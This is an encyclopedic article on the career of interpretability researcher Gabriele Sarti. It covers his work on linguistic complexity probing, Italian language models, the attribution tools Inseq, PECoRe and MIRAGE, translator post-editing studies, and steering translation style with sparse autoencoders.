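# Gabriele Sarti: career and research in language model interpretability

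## Education in Québec and Trieste, and first research on Italian and on sentence difficulty (to 2021)

Gabriele Sarti is an Italian researcher in interpretability, the study of how a language model's inputs and internal workings lead to its outputs. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Sarti has been a postdoctoral research associate at Northeastern University in Boston since 2026. According to the university's page *Gabriele Sarti*, he works on a nationwide computing facility for studying language models.

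Sarti first earned a computer science degree in Québec, Canada. He then took a master's in Data Science and Scientific Computing, run jointly by the University of Trieste and the International School for Advanced Studies (SISSA) in the same city, with a scholarship from SISSA. He wrote his thesis in a SISSA lab, whose profile of him doesn't give the year of his Québec degree. In 2019 he interned in Pisa at the ItaliaNLP Lab, part of the Institute for Computational Linguistics of Italy's national research council (ILC-CNR). Researchers there build tools that measure the grammar of sentences: how long they are, how deeply their clauses nest, and how far apart related words are. Sarti used those measurements in most of what he published over the next two years.

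### The thesis

Felice Dell'Orletta of the Pisa institute and Davide Crepaldi of SISSA jointly supervised the thesis, *Interpreting Neural Language Models for Linguistic Complexity Assessment*, which is dated 2020, with no month. It is about what makes a sentence hard to read and what happens inside a language model that learns to predict this. *Interpreting Models of Linguistic Complexity* (Sarti, 2020), released with the thesis, includes recordings of readers' eye movements, articles rewritten for different reading levels, and garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the reader settles on one structure and has to abandon it at the final word.

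A language model turns each token of a sentence into a long list of numbers and recalculates those numbers at each layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. People can't interpret them directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression model that predicts a known fact about the sentence, such as its number of words, from the activations alone. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it.

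Unlike today's chatbots, the models Sarti probed at this stage learned by filling in words blanked out of a sentence, and they are used mainly to represent text rather than to write it. Like chatbots, they have layers and activations, and probes work on them in the same way.

### "That Looks Hard"

The fullest published account of this line of work is a June 2021 workshop paper, *That Looks Hard* (Sarti, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2021), which compares two notions of difficulty. (Dominique Brunato is a researcher at the Pisa institute.) The first is based on the eye movements of 14 native English speakers reading an Agatha Christie novel, which provided 4,041 sentences after very short ones were dropped. The second is based on how difficult people said sentences were, using 1,115 sentences of newspaper English that each had 20 ratings from 1 to 7 before filtering. No sentence appears in both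 sets, so the paper compares patterns in the two collections, not two measurements of the same sentence.

The authors computed about 100 grammatical features for every sentence and checked which ones correlated with difficulty. Sentence length had the strongest correlation on every measure. When they compared only sentences of roughly equal length, raters found sentences with numerals harder, but numerals never correlated strongly with eye movements. Subordinate clauses were associated with higher difficulty ratings across the whole collection but with lower ratings among sentences of similar length, so a long sentence full of subordinate clauses may seem hard mostly because of its length.

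The authors then used two models to predict the difficulty scores. They gave the 100 features to a support vector machine, a fairly simple statistical model. They gave only the raw text to ALBERT, a compact language model, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that each method accounts for (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The first column of figures is for a crude baseline, which guesses the average score of training sentences of similar length.

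| Measure | Length baseline | Grammatical features | Fine-tuned ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Number of fixations | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| First-pass reading time | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Total fixation time | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Time on backward eye movements | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The high figures for eye-tracking are less impressive than they look, because each gaze measure is summed over all the words in a sentence. Longer sentences therefore score higher almost automatically, and the baseline alone achieves most of the performance. Grammatical features improve predictions most for the human ratings. The two methods perform almost equally well even though ALBERT was given no grammatical features, so it may have learned them on its own.

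To find out, Sarti and colleagues trained one probe per feature on ALBERT's final-layer activations for 18,079 other English sentences, before and after fine-tuning the model. Before fine-tuning, the probes recovered little, with an R² of 0.26 for sentence length and 0.18 for syntactic tree depth. Those figures rose to 0.76 and 0.48 after fine-tuning on difficulty ratings, and to 0.91 and 0.60 after fine-tuning on eye movements. R² barely changed for many other features. For lexical density, the share of content words in a sentence, it stayed at 0.05 or below throughout.

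Perhaps any fine-tuning amplifies whatever the model already represents best, and that happened to be sentence length. Sarti and his coauthors tested this by fine-tuning again on only sentences of nine to eleven tokens, where length can hardly help. With ratings as the target, the probe score for sentence length dropped to 0.18, below its level before fine-tuning, while the scores for word length (0.07 to 0.22) and numerals (0.08 to 0.16) improved. Both of these features had correlated with the ratings once length was fixed. With eye movements as the target, the score for sentence length still rose to 0.51. The task does seem to shape what the model represents, but the subset had only 173 rated sentences, against 899 with eye-tracking, and part of the contrast between the two targets may come from that.

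The authors write that better probe scores are not direct proof that the model uses the grammatical information when it predicts difficulty. A probe can find information that the model does not use, which is a known weakness of the method, and the 2021 experiments do not resolve this problem.

### The same problem in Italian

Sarti had already worked on the Italian version of the prediction task in AcCompl-It, a shared task at the 2020 round of EVALITA, the evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Teams built systems to predict how native speakers had rated each sentence's complexity and its acceptability as Italian, and the organisers scored the systems on hidden test data. Researchers from Pisa, including Brunato and Dell'Orletta, organised the task with colleagues in Pavia and Trento.

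Only 2,012 sentences had human ratings for complexity and 1,339 for acceptability, so Sarti (2020), in *UmBERTo-MTSA @ AcCompl-It*, used models to rate more. He trained five copies of UmBERTo, an Italian language model, each on a different four-fifths of the rated sentences, and used all five to score 37,344 unrated ones. A new copy learned to predict the five sets of scores as five parallel tasks, was then trained on the human ratings, and averaged its five predictions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings in cross-validation from 0.84 to 0.88 for complexity and from 0.90 to 0.91 for acceptability. A simpler variant, which merged the five scores into one before training, reached 0.87 and 0.91, so nearly all the benefit came from the extra sentences rather than the parallel tasks.

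On the hidden test data, the system scored 0.83 for complexity and 0.88 for acceptability, against baselines of 0.50 and 0.30, and ranked first in both. The margin over the baselines is better evidence for the method than the ranking, because *AcCompl-it @ EVALITA2020* (Brunato, Chesi and colleagues, 2020) lists only one other participant, whose rule-based system predicted complexity less well than sentence length alone.

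### Student society, public projects and Aindo

Sarti was a founding member of the AI Student Society (AI2S), a nonprofit that students of the Trieste master's set up to run events on artificial intelligence and data science. The society was still active after he left, and the University of Trieste (2024) announced him as a guest speaker at one of its public evenings, in a city theatre in December 2024.

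He also helped create a workshop that used games to teach schoolchildren the basics of computational linguistics. *Teaching NLP with Bracelets and Restaurant Menus* (Pannitto, Busso and colleagues, 2021) describes the material, which the team presented around Italy in 2019 and 2020. Malvina Nissim of the University of Groningen, later one of his doctoral supervisors, was a co-author.

Another student project, prompted by the pandemic, was the *Covid-19 Semantic Browser*, which searched more than 44,000 scientific articles on coronaviruses using language models adapted to scientific and biomedical text. It matched meaning rather than keywords, so a full question about the effects of Covid-19 on newborn babies and pregnant women worked better than the words "Covid-19 pregnant women". The University of Trieste credited Sarti, then a master's student, with devising it.

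From about 2020 to 2021 he worked as a research scientist at Aindo, a Trieste startup that three young graduates had founded inside SISSA in 2018. According to SISSA's *Ready to scale up*, Aindo's main product generates synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. An organisation can analyse or share these records without exposing the people in the original data.

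### Models that write Italian

Sarti first tried generating Italian text with Ginevra Carbone, a doctoral student in Trieste, using the letters of the Triestine novelist Italo Svevo. In *ETC-NLG*, Carbone and Sarti (2020) wanted a model to write on a chosen topic without retraining it for each one. They built on an existing technique that combines a language model, which assigns a probability p(x) to a text x, with a small classifier, which estimates p(a|x), the probability that the text is about topic a. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is proportional to p(x|a), the probability of the text given the topic, which is the distribution needed to generate text on that topic.

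The method works token by token. The classifier scores the text so far, and the program calculates a small change to the model's stored activations that would make the topic more likely. It applies that change, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's unmodified output, and then picks the next token. Changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs is now called steering.

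The classifier usually needs many texts with topic labels, which are scarce in Italian, so Carbone and Sarti used a topic model, which groups documents by theme, to label texts automatically. The classifier agreed with these labels 95% of the time on Italian proceedings of the European Parliament. On Svevo's letters, 5,419 passages full of dialect and old-fashioned phrasing, agreement was 51%, and only 62% with labels from human experts, which is too low for the classifier to guide the generator well.

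Sarti made his larger contribution to Italian after moving to Groningen for his doctorate. He and Nissim built IT5, an Italian version of T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, such as an article into a summary, or a passage and a question into an answer. A multilingual version, mT5, already covered Italian and about a hundred other languages. The argument for a separate Italian model was that a network covering so many languages uses much of its capacity on the others. *IT5* (Sarti and Nissim, 2022) presented three model sizes in March 2022, and the conference version of May 2024 added a fourth.

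The training text came from the Italian part of the web collection used for mT5, about 359 gigabytes. Sarti and Nissim (2024) note in *IT5* that earlier checks of that collection across languages had found that 16% of sampled documents had the wrong language label and 11% contained no real language. They removed obscenities, stray program code, cookie notices and fragments, and kept 215 gigabytes, or roughly 41 billion words in 103 million documents. The models learned by filling in hidden stretches of text. The three standard sizes have 60, 220 and 738 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

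The IT5 paper reports that IT5 beat multilingual models and earlier systems on six of eight Italian tasks. The gain in efficiency is clearest in question answering, where the middle-sized IT5, with 220 million parameters, scored 0.761 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and a multilingual mT5 with 580 million scored 0.757. Part of the difference in size comes from mT5's larger vocabulary, which covers many languages.

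One of the two exceptions was rewriting formal Italian as informal, where the differences are mostly tiny and the training data was machine-translated English forum posts. Sarti and Nissim suspect that translation errors hurt the Italian models' performance. They name news summarisation as the other exception, but in their published scores the largest IT5 has the best word overlap with the reference summaries on that task too (0.377, against 0.340 for the better mT5).

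Larger models did not reliably perform better. On Wikipedia summaries, the largest IT5 scored 0.335, below the middle one's 0.369. The authors suspect that the largest model was not trained properly because their hardware allowed at most 128 examples per training step, compared with 2,048 for the original T5. Other researchers still adopted the models quickly, including Dell'Orletta's group in Pisa, where Papucci, De Nigris and colleagues (2022) evaluated them extensively within the year.

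The scores do not measure whether the output is true, and Sarti and Nissim advise using the models only for research. In one of their examples, IT5 summarized an article about a company that had published an audiobook read by the comic actor Paolo Villaggio. The summary was fluent but wrongly named Villaggio as the company's founder.

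## Doctorate at Groningen: tools that trace what a language model relied on (2021 to 2024)

Sarti's doctorate, in the computational linguistics group (GroNLP) at the University of Groningen, was about machine translation; IT5 was a side project. Arianna Bisazza and Malvina Nissim supervised him, with Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University as co-supervisor. Most of the money came from the Dutch Research Council through InDeep, a consortium that runs from 2021 to 2026 and works on explaining models of text, speech and music. Its partners include the University of Amsterdam, the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte and Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

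Professional translators now spend much of their time correcting machine translations, a task called post-editing. In *InDeep × NMT*, Sarti and Bisazza (2022) wanted to make this less like passive proofreading by giving translators tools to understand and steer the system. They noted that most research on explaining translation systems had aimed at theoretical insight and seldom involved users. They planned to develop the methods first and try them with working translators later. They also planned to check whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched what the model did.

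### How attribution works

Feature attribution scores each input token by how much it influenced a given output. The obvious method, removing a token and seeing what changes, works badly. Sarti explained why in a guest lecture at Northeastern in February 2026, using the example "Welcome back, ladies and", which a model will very probably continue with "gentlemen". If removing "ladies" makes "gentlemen" much less likely, then "ladies" influenced the prediction. But no neutral word can fill the gap, and a strange replacement can make the model behave as it never would on ordinary text. Averaging over many random replacements helps, but it requires running the model again for every replacement of every token.

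Gradients get around this. The list of numbers that stands for a token as it enters the model is its embedding, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model and choose a quantity to explain, usually the probability p of the token it produced.
2. Calculate the gradient of p with respect to each input token's embedding. The gradient gives, for every number in the embedding, how fast p would change if that number changed slightly.
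3. Reduce each token's gradient to a single score, for example its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares): s_j = ‖∇_j p‖₂ for input token j.
4. Add the new token to the input and repeat for the next one.

If embeddings had only two numbers, a token with the gradient (0.3, −0.4) would score 0.5. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the norm measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token made the output more or less likely. Some researchers add up the numbers instead, which keeps the sign. Sarti told the students that the field has no agreed way to combine the numbers into one score.

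The scores depend heavily on the quantity chosen in the first step. Given "Can you stop the dog from", a model predicts "barking", and plain gradients give "from" the highest score because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", while "dog" gets almost none. But a person who asks "why barking?" usually means "why barking and not, say, crying?" Contrastive attribution, which Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed for language models in 2022, measures that contrast by taking the gradient of p(barking) − p(crying). "From" suits both verbs, so its score falls, and "dog" becomes important.

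One backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust a model, computes the gradients for all input tokens at once. Full attribution takes a lot of computation because it repeats this pass for every generated token. For a prompt of m tokens and an answer of n tokens, it takes n backward passes and produces nm + n(n−1)/2 scores. A 500-token answer to a 5,000-token prompt would need 500 passes and produce about 2.6 million scores, far too many for anyone to read.

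### Inseq

When Sarti started, most attribution software was for classifiers, which give one answer per input. He became the main developer of Inseq, a free Python library that applies attribution to models that generate text, and built it with Nils Feldhus, Ludwig Sickert and Oskar van der Wal. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which Nissim and Bisazza co-authored, presented the library at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In three lines of code, a user can load a model from Hugging Face, pick one of about a dozen attribution methods, and get a table with the input tokens down the side and the generated tokens along the top.

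The paper's main case study examined gender bias. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so a system translating "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") into English has to choose a pronoun. The authors completed the sentence with 49 occupations. The model wrote "she" for only five of them and never used a gender-neutral form. The authors compared the attribution scores with American labour statistics. With plain gradients, the occupation word tended to score higher the further the occupation was from an even split of men and women (a rank correlation of 0.25). With integrated gradients, a method that needs more computation, the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

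The study's strongest result came from a test that did not use attribution. The researchers swapped "she" for "he" and recorded the change in the pronoun's probability, which had a correlation of −0.44 with the percentage of women in the occupation. In the same comparison, the attribution scores for the occupation word showed no significant correlation. The case study is good evidence that the translation model is biased, but weaker evidence that attribution is the best way to detect that bias.

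In a second case study, Sarti and colleagues looked for where GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, stores facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Earlier researchers had located these facts by corrupting the input and restoring activations one position and layer at a time, which takes many runs. Sarti's team used a contrastive gradient (Paris against Rome, for instance) on the model's intermediate activations and got similar results from one forward and one backward pass per statement. In his lecture, Sarti called this method much coarser than the earlier one. Attribution patching, a related shortcut that appeared at about the same time, became far more popular.

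In *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of his thesis, Sarti (2026) reports Inseq's "widespread adoption" in studies of bias in machine translation. The 2023 paper warned users not to rely on Inseq's explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings, because researchers still disagreed about how reliable attribution methods are.

### PECoRe: which words depended on the context?

Inseq made attribution easy to run but didn't solve the problem of those millions of scores. Researchers usually dealt with them by choosing in advance which word to explain, such as a pronoun in a sentence written to test for gender bias, but this only finds problems someone has already thought of. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) proposed PECoRe, a method that selects the words automatically. They presented it at the ICLR machine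 learning conference in 2024.

Sarti often explains it with two sentences: "I moved the table. It was very heavy." The French pronoun for "it" must match the gender of "table", which is feminine, so the right translation of the second sentence is "Elle était très lourde". A model given only the second sentence lacks this information and may well write "Il". Here the context is the first sentence and its French translation.

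PECoRe begins by looking for context-sensitive tokens. The model translates with the context present. The program then removes the context, forces the model through the same translation token by token, and compares the two probability distributions at each position. The measure that worked best is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

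D(P_ctx ‖ P_no-ctx) = Σ P_ctx(v) · ln [P_ctx(v) / P_no-ctx(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The following probabilities for the first French word are invented for illustration, and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next token | With context | Without context | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 × ln(8) = 1.66 |
| Il | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 × ln(1/6) = −0.18 |
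| C' | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1/3) = −0.11 |

The divergence is 1.37. At the next position, suppose "était" has a probability of 0.90 with context and 0.85 without, and the other tokens share the remainder. The divergence there is only about 0.01. PECoRe flags a token if its score is more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. If the other four tokens (counting the full stop) all score 0.01, the cut-off is about 0.83 and only "Elle" passes. "Lourde" is also feminine, but "Elle" comes before it in both runs, so the model can predict the feminine form without the mention of the table.

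The program then traces each flagged token back to the context. It asks what the model would have written at that position without the context, which in this example is "Il", and so gets a natural alternative for contrastive attribution without anyone having to think one up. Each context token c_j receives the score

a_j = ‖∇_j [p(Elle) − p(Il)]‖₂,

with both probabilities calculated while the context is present. The invented gap is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the scores show which context tokens it is most sensitive to. One would hope for "table" and "la table". This is the version Sarti teaches. The 2023 paper tested two close relatives, which take the gradient of the KL divergence itself or of the difference between the flagged token's probabilities with and without context.

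Sarti and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French translations in which people had marked both the context-dependent word and the clue to it. They used 250 examples from film and television subtitles and 400 handwritten ones. They also had to train the translation models to use context. The table shows how often the best of the three models got the ambiguous word right.

| Test set | Before training with context | After | Right only when context is present |
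|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns, handwritten | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| Word choice, handwritten | 31% | 38% | 10% |

The gap between the last two columns reflects the quarter of subtitle examples in which the model was right with or without context, often because the correct answer was masculine and the model defaults to masculine. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how often the model understood the context.

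KL divergence identified the words annotators had marked as context-sensitive at least as well as measures that use only the chosen token's probability. Some of its apparent errors were words that did depend on the context but that annotators hadn't marked, because the test targeted a different kind of word. The gradient methods were the most dependable for tracing words back to their clues, though results varied a lot from sentence to sentence. On the pronoun tests, agreement with the annotators dropped when PECoRe had to find the context-sensitive words itself instead of receiving them from the annotators. The usual kind of test supplies these words, so it probably overstates how well these methods work.

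PECoRe gave its most interesting results on ordinary Wikipedia text with no annotations. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. The model translated this as the feminine "elles", although French uses the masculine for a mixed pair, and PECoRe traced the mistake to the market women. In another passage, the model turned a sports score of 26-00 into "26:00", which PECoRe traced to a kick-off time of 10:00 in the previous sentence. Sarti said of the second error, "I would have never thought of that myself". His remark shows why it is useful that PECoRe doesn't need a hypothesis to start from.

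### MIRAGE: citations from inside the model

PECoRe can also be used outside translation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt, and PECoRe can treat those documents as the context to remove. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to produce source citations. Jirui Qi, another Groningen researcher, led the work and shared first authorship with Sarti. Their method, MIRAGE, flags the tokens in an answer that depend on the documents, traces them back to the highest-scoring document tokens, and cites the documents that contain those tokens. It needs two forward passes plus one backward pass per flagged token, so checking an answer with few flagged tokens takes fairly little compute.

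Existing methods got citations either by having a separate model judge whether a document supports a sentence or by having the answering model write its own citations. Neither method shows whether the document affected the answer, since a model may answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to support it.

The first test compared MIRAGE with human judgements of which documents supported short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Qi and colleagues could use only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples where the model reproduced the exact answer that people had judged. MIRAGE matched the annotators' judgements 83.4% of the time without any labelled data, and 86.7% with its threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. A separate judging model with 11 billion parameters matched them 68.0% of the time, or 84.2% when Google Translate first translated everything into English.

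The second test compared MIRAGE with self-citation on longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Precision is the share of citations that were correct, and recall is the extent to which the cited documents covered the answer's content. F1 combines the two. The MIRAGE figures are for its better setting, which keeps the top 5% of document tokens.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
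|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly beat self-citation on Zephyr and roughly tied with it on LLaMA 2, where MIRAGE found more of the right sources but also cited more wrong ones. With the other setting, which keeps the top three tokens, MIRAGE scored slightly below self-citation on LLaMA 2 (25.1). Self-citation was also a weak baseline, because both models were small, neither had been trained to cite, and they left more than half of their sentences without any citation. Sarti acknowledged in 2026 that newer models cite much better, though he still doubted that they could report reliably on their own workings.

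The same 11-billion-parameter judging model decided which citations were correct in this second test, with no human scoring. The paper gives an example of how the model can go wrong. An answer claimed that entering a code *prevents* false alarms, but the document said that the code *stops* the siren once it has gone off. The judging model accepted the citation because the wording was so similar, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

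MIRAGE looks for documents that influenced an answer, but that influence can make the answer worse, so a citation doesn't show that the answer is correct. In Sarti's own demonstration, a very small model was asked about the most successful player in the history of the NBA and answered "Steven John". The scores pointed to a document containing those names, so a reader who saw only the citation might have trusted the wrong answer more. Without the documents, the model would have begun a different name, which Sarti took to be Stephen Curry's, a much more sensible answer.

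### Do the scores show what the model did?

In 2009, to make a point about careless statistics, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found, using standard statistics, that parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Attribution, probes and several other methods can give convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For attribution, the paper cites 2018 work in which heat maps still looked plausible after the researchers had randomised the network's weights. It also cites examples of inputs altered so that the attribution changed completely but the output stayed the same.

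The paper proposes running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and trusting only findings that stand out against the copy's results. It demonstrates this on probes, where the comparison removed some false findings and shrank others considerably.

Human labels can't show whether an explanation is faithful to what the model relied on, because they measure plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks right to people. Suppose a model is given "After she finished working, the pretty manager went home because" and continues with "she". People would point to the earlier "she" as the reason. If the attribution method points to "pretty", it may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relies on a stereotype. The labels can't distinguish these two cases. Sarti and colleagues state that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. The MIRAGE paper calls its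 citations faithful but measures their plausibility. It supports the claim of faithfulness with a few worked examples and the argument that the method uses the model's own calculations.

Sarti argues that attribution is a source of hypotheses, which other methods should then test. In the lecture he showed an older model that answered "yes" to "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" The attribution scores were high for the function words and low for the numbers, which suggested that the model was ignoring the sum. He confirmed this by changing the 6 to a 7, after which the model still answered "yes". Sarti stressed that the scores alone "didn't give us any causal confirmation". For claims about a model's internal workings, he recommends following up with experiments that alter activations and measure the effect. These experiments are slow on long texts, so researchers can use attribution to decide where to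 start.

That defence is reasonable for attribution as a research tool, but much weaker for citations shown to the public, where nobody will run the follow-up experiment. The follow-up experiments are also open to doubt. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, causal methods can also find explanations in random networks, partly because large networks often have several routes to the same output, so blocking one changes nothing. Sarti describes the same difficulty with inputs. If a document mentions a fact twice, removing the mention with the highest score may make no difference, because the model can use the other.

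These objections apply less to PECoRe's search for context-sensitive words than to the gradients that link those words to particular clues. The search is already a simple experiment that removes the context and measures how the output changes, though it is slightly artificial because it forces the model through a text it might not have written. Sarti said in a 2026 talk that the plain gradients used in the original studies were "pretty bad" on long contexts, where the scores were spread thinly over the whole text. He now prefers newer methods that correct the gradients for known quirks of language models and take about the same amount of compute.

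Sarti also co-wrote *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024), a technical introduction to research on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It covers the methods for studying these models and the internal mechanisms that researchers had found with those methods. Javier Ferrando of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya led the work, and Bisazza and Marta Costa-jussà of Meta were the other co-authors. Sarti has also co-organised BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks that process language.

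## Amazon internship, studies with translators and the finished thesis (2022 to 2025)

Sarti and Bisazza wanted their field studies to show whether interpretability tools made post-editing faster and more enjoyable. The first study measured how much ordinary machine translation, with no new tools added, helps professional translators, and whether the help depends on the language. Earlier studies had mostly covered one language pair each, with different texts and software, so their results were hard to compare.

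### DivEMT: how much time does machine translation save?

In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professionals translated the same English texts into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese, with three translators per language. The texts were 112 short extracts from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, totalling 9,626 words. Sarti and Bisazza wrote the paper with Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral, both at Groningen.

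The translators worked in three ways: from scratch, by correcting Google Translate, and by correcting mBART-50, an open multilingual model. For each language, three translators worked on every text, each in a different way. Software logged their keystrokes, pauses and times. The table gives median speeds in English words per minute. The percentages are also medians, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the speeds.

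| Language | From scratch | Correcting Google | Correcting mBART-50 | Gain with Google | Gain with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 32% | 23% |

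Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in every case, but the size of the gain varied greatly. The mBART-50 column allows the fairer comparison between languages, because that model was trained on a similar amount of translated text for each (104,000 to 233,000 sentence pairs). The gain was largest for Dutch and Italian, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms. It was small for Ukrainian, which is also related to English but has many more word forms.

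In his thesis summary, Sarti calls similarity between languages a key factor, but the 2022 paper says that six languages are too few to establish a cause. The study also had only three translators per language, and the Google column fits the explanation less well, since Arabic gained more than Ukrainian. The study did not check the quality of the finished translations, so the translators could have been faster partly because they were less accurate.

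Developers usually judge translation systems with automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, and COMET, a neural network trained to imitate human quality ratings. Within each language, these scores correctly ranked Google above mBART-50, but they were poor predictors of how the time saved would differ between languages. Google's Dutch translations had the lowest BLEU and COMET scores of its six languages but saved the most time, while its Vietnamese translations had by far the highest BLEU score (45.1, against 29.1 for Dutch) and saved the least. BLEU was not designed to compare languages, but an agency that set its rates by such scores would pay some translators unfairly, which is one of the authors' concerns.

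Four of the 18 translators felt that post-editing was slower than working from scratch, although it was faster for everyone, according to the logs. Sarti and colleagues suspect that people remember the worst machine translations, not the average ones.

### RAMP: choosing formality and gender

In 2022 Sarti also worked in New York as an applied scientist intern at AWS AI Labs, a research group in Amazon's cloud business. There he studied how to control formality and gender in machine translation. English "you" can be formal or informal, but a company writing to a customer in French has to choose between the formal "vous" and the informal "tu". A Dutch translator of "Cook became a novelist" has to choose between the masculine "schrijver" and the feminine "schrijfster". The standard solution was to train a translation system on examples labelled for formality or gender, but few languages have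 such data.

With six Amazon researchers, including Maria Nadejde, Sarti tried to get the same control from a general language model through its prompt alone. An ordinary prompt of this kind contains a few sample translations in the desired style, picked at random, followed by the new sentence. Sarti, Htut and colleagues (2023), in *RAMP*, made two changes:

1. A small model represents each English sentence as a vector, a list of numbers. The program picks the 16 labelled examples whose vectors u are closest to the new sentence's vector v by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
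2. After each sample translation, the program adds a sentence naming the words that carry the style, for instance that the translation is formal because it uses "Vous". Human annotators had already marked these words in the data.

The table shows results for BLOOM, an open model with about 175 billion parameters. Classifiers checked whether the translations had the requested formality or gender.

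| Method | Right formality | COMET | Right gender | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 94.0% | 0.691 | 70.4% | 0.679 |
| Random examples with marked words | 97.0% | 0.688 | 72.5% | 0.674 |
| RAMP (similar examples with marked words) | 97.0% | 0.711 | 81.8% | 0.699 |
| Specialised translation system | 69.3% | 0.454 | 86.4% | 0.750 |

Marking the words accounts for all of the improvement in formality, while most of the improvement in gender comes from choosing similar examples. RAMP outperformed the specialised system in both translation quality and control for formality, but did worse on both for gender. The thesis summary's claim that RAMP outperformed specialised systems on both measures therefore holds only for formality.

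The researchers also tried examples in other languages, such as Spanish examples for a French translation, which would help when the target language has no labelled data. RAMP still beat random examples, but only slightly (62.2% against 59.6% for formality, and 67.3% against 63.3% for gender). Similar examples can also mislead the model. For a sentence about a man worth "over 20 billion dollars", RAMP retrieved several sentences containing the word "million", and the model described him in Spanish as only a "millonario" (millionaire).

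### Imitating a particular translator

In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model translate novels in the style of a particular human translator. Formality is easy to request in a prompt, but a literary translator's style is much harder to describe. They used novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English. One translation of an Italian novel, for example, has "The sea plays funny tricks" where another has "The sea makes extraordinary changes". Daniel Scalena, of the universities of Groningen and Milano-Bicocca, led the project, and he and Sarti contributed equally.

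They first trained classifiers to tell the two translators and the machine apart, then used these classifiers to judge style. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average. Two people who only had to tell human from machine translation in 100 paragraphs were right about 60% of the time, so the classifiers evidently pick up on differences that readers hardly notice.

The steering method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that re-describes a model's activations in a form that is easier to interpret. A single activation number usually plays a part in many unrelated things. The autoencoder takes the list of activations z at one layer and converts it into a much longer list h, in which nearly all the numbers are zero:

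h = ReLU((z − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc), and z* = h W_dec + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b so that the reconstruction z* stays close to z while few entries of h are active. Each entry of h is a feature that ideally responds to one recognisable property of the text. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so the team used ones that other researchers had released for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

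To find the features related to a translator's style, Scalena and his colleagues gave the model prompts containing that person's translations, and contrasting prompts containing machine translations or the other translator's work. They recorded the features at the last token of each of 20 prompts per side. For every feature X they calculated the mutual information with the label Y (target style or not):

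I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

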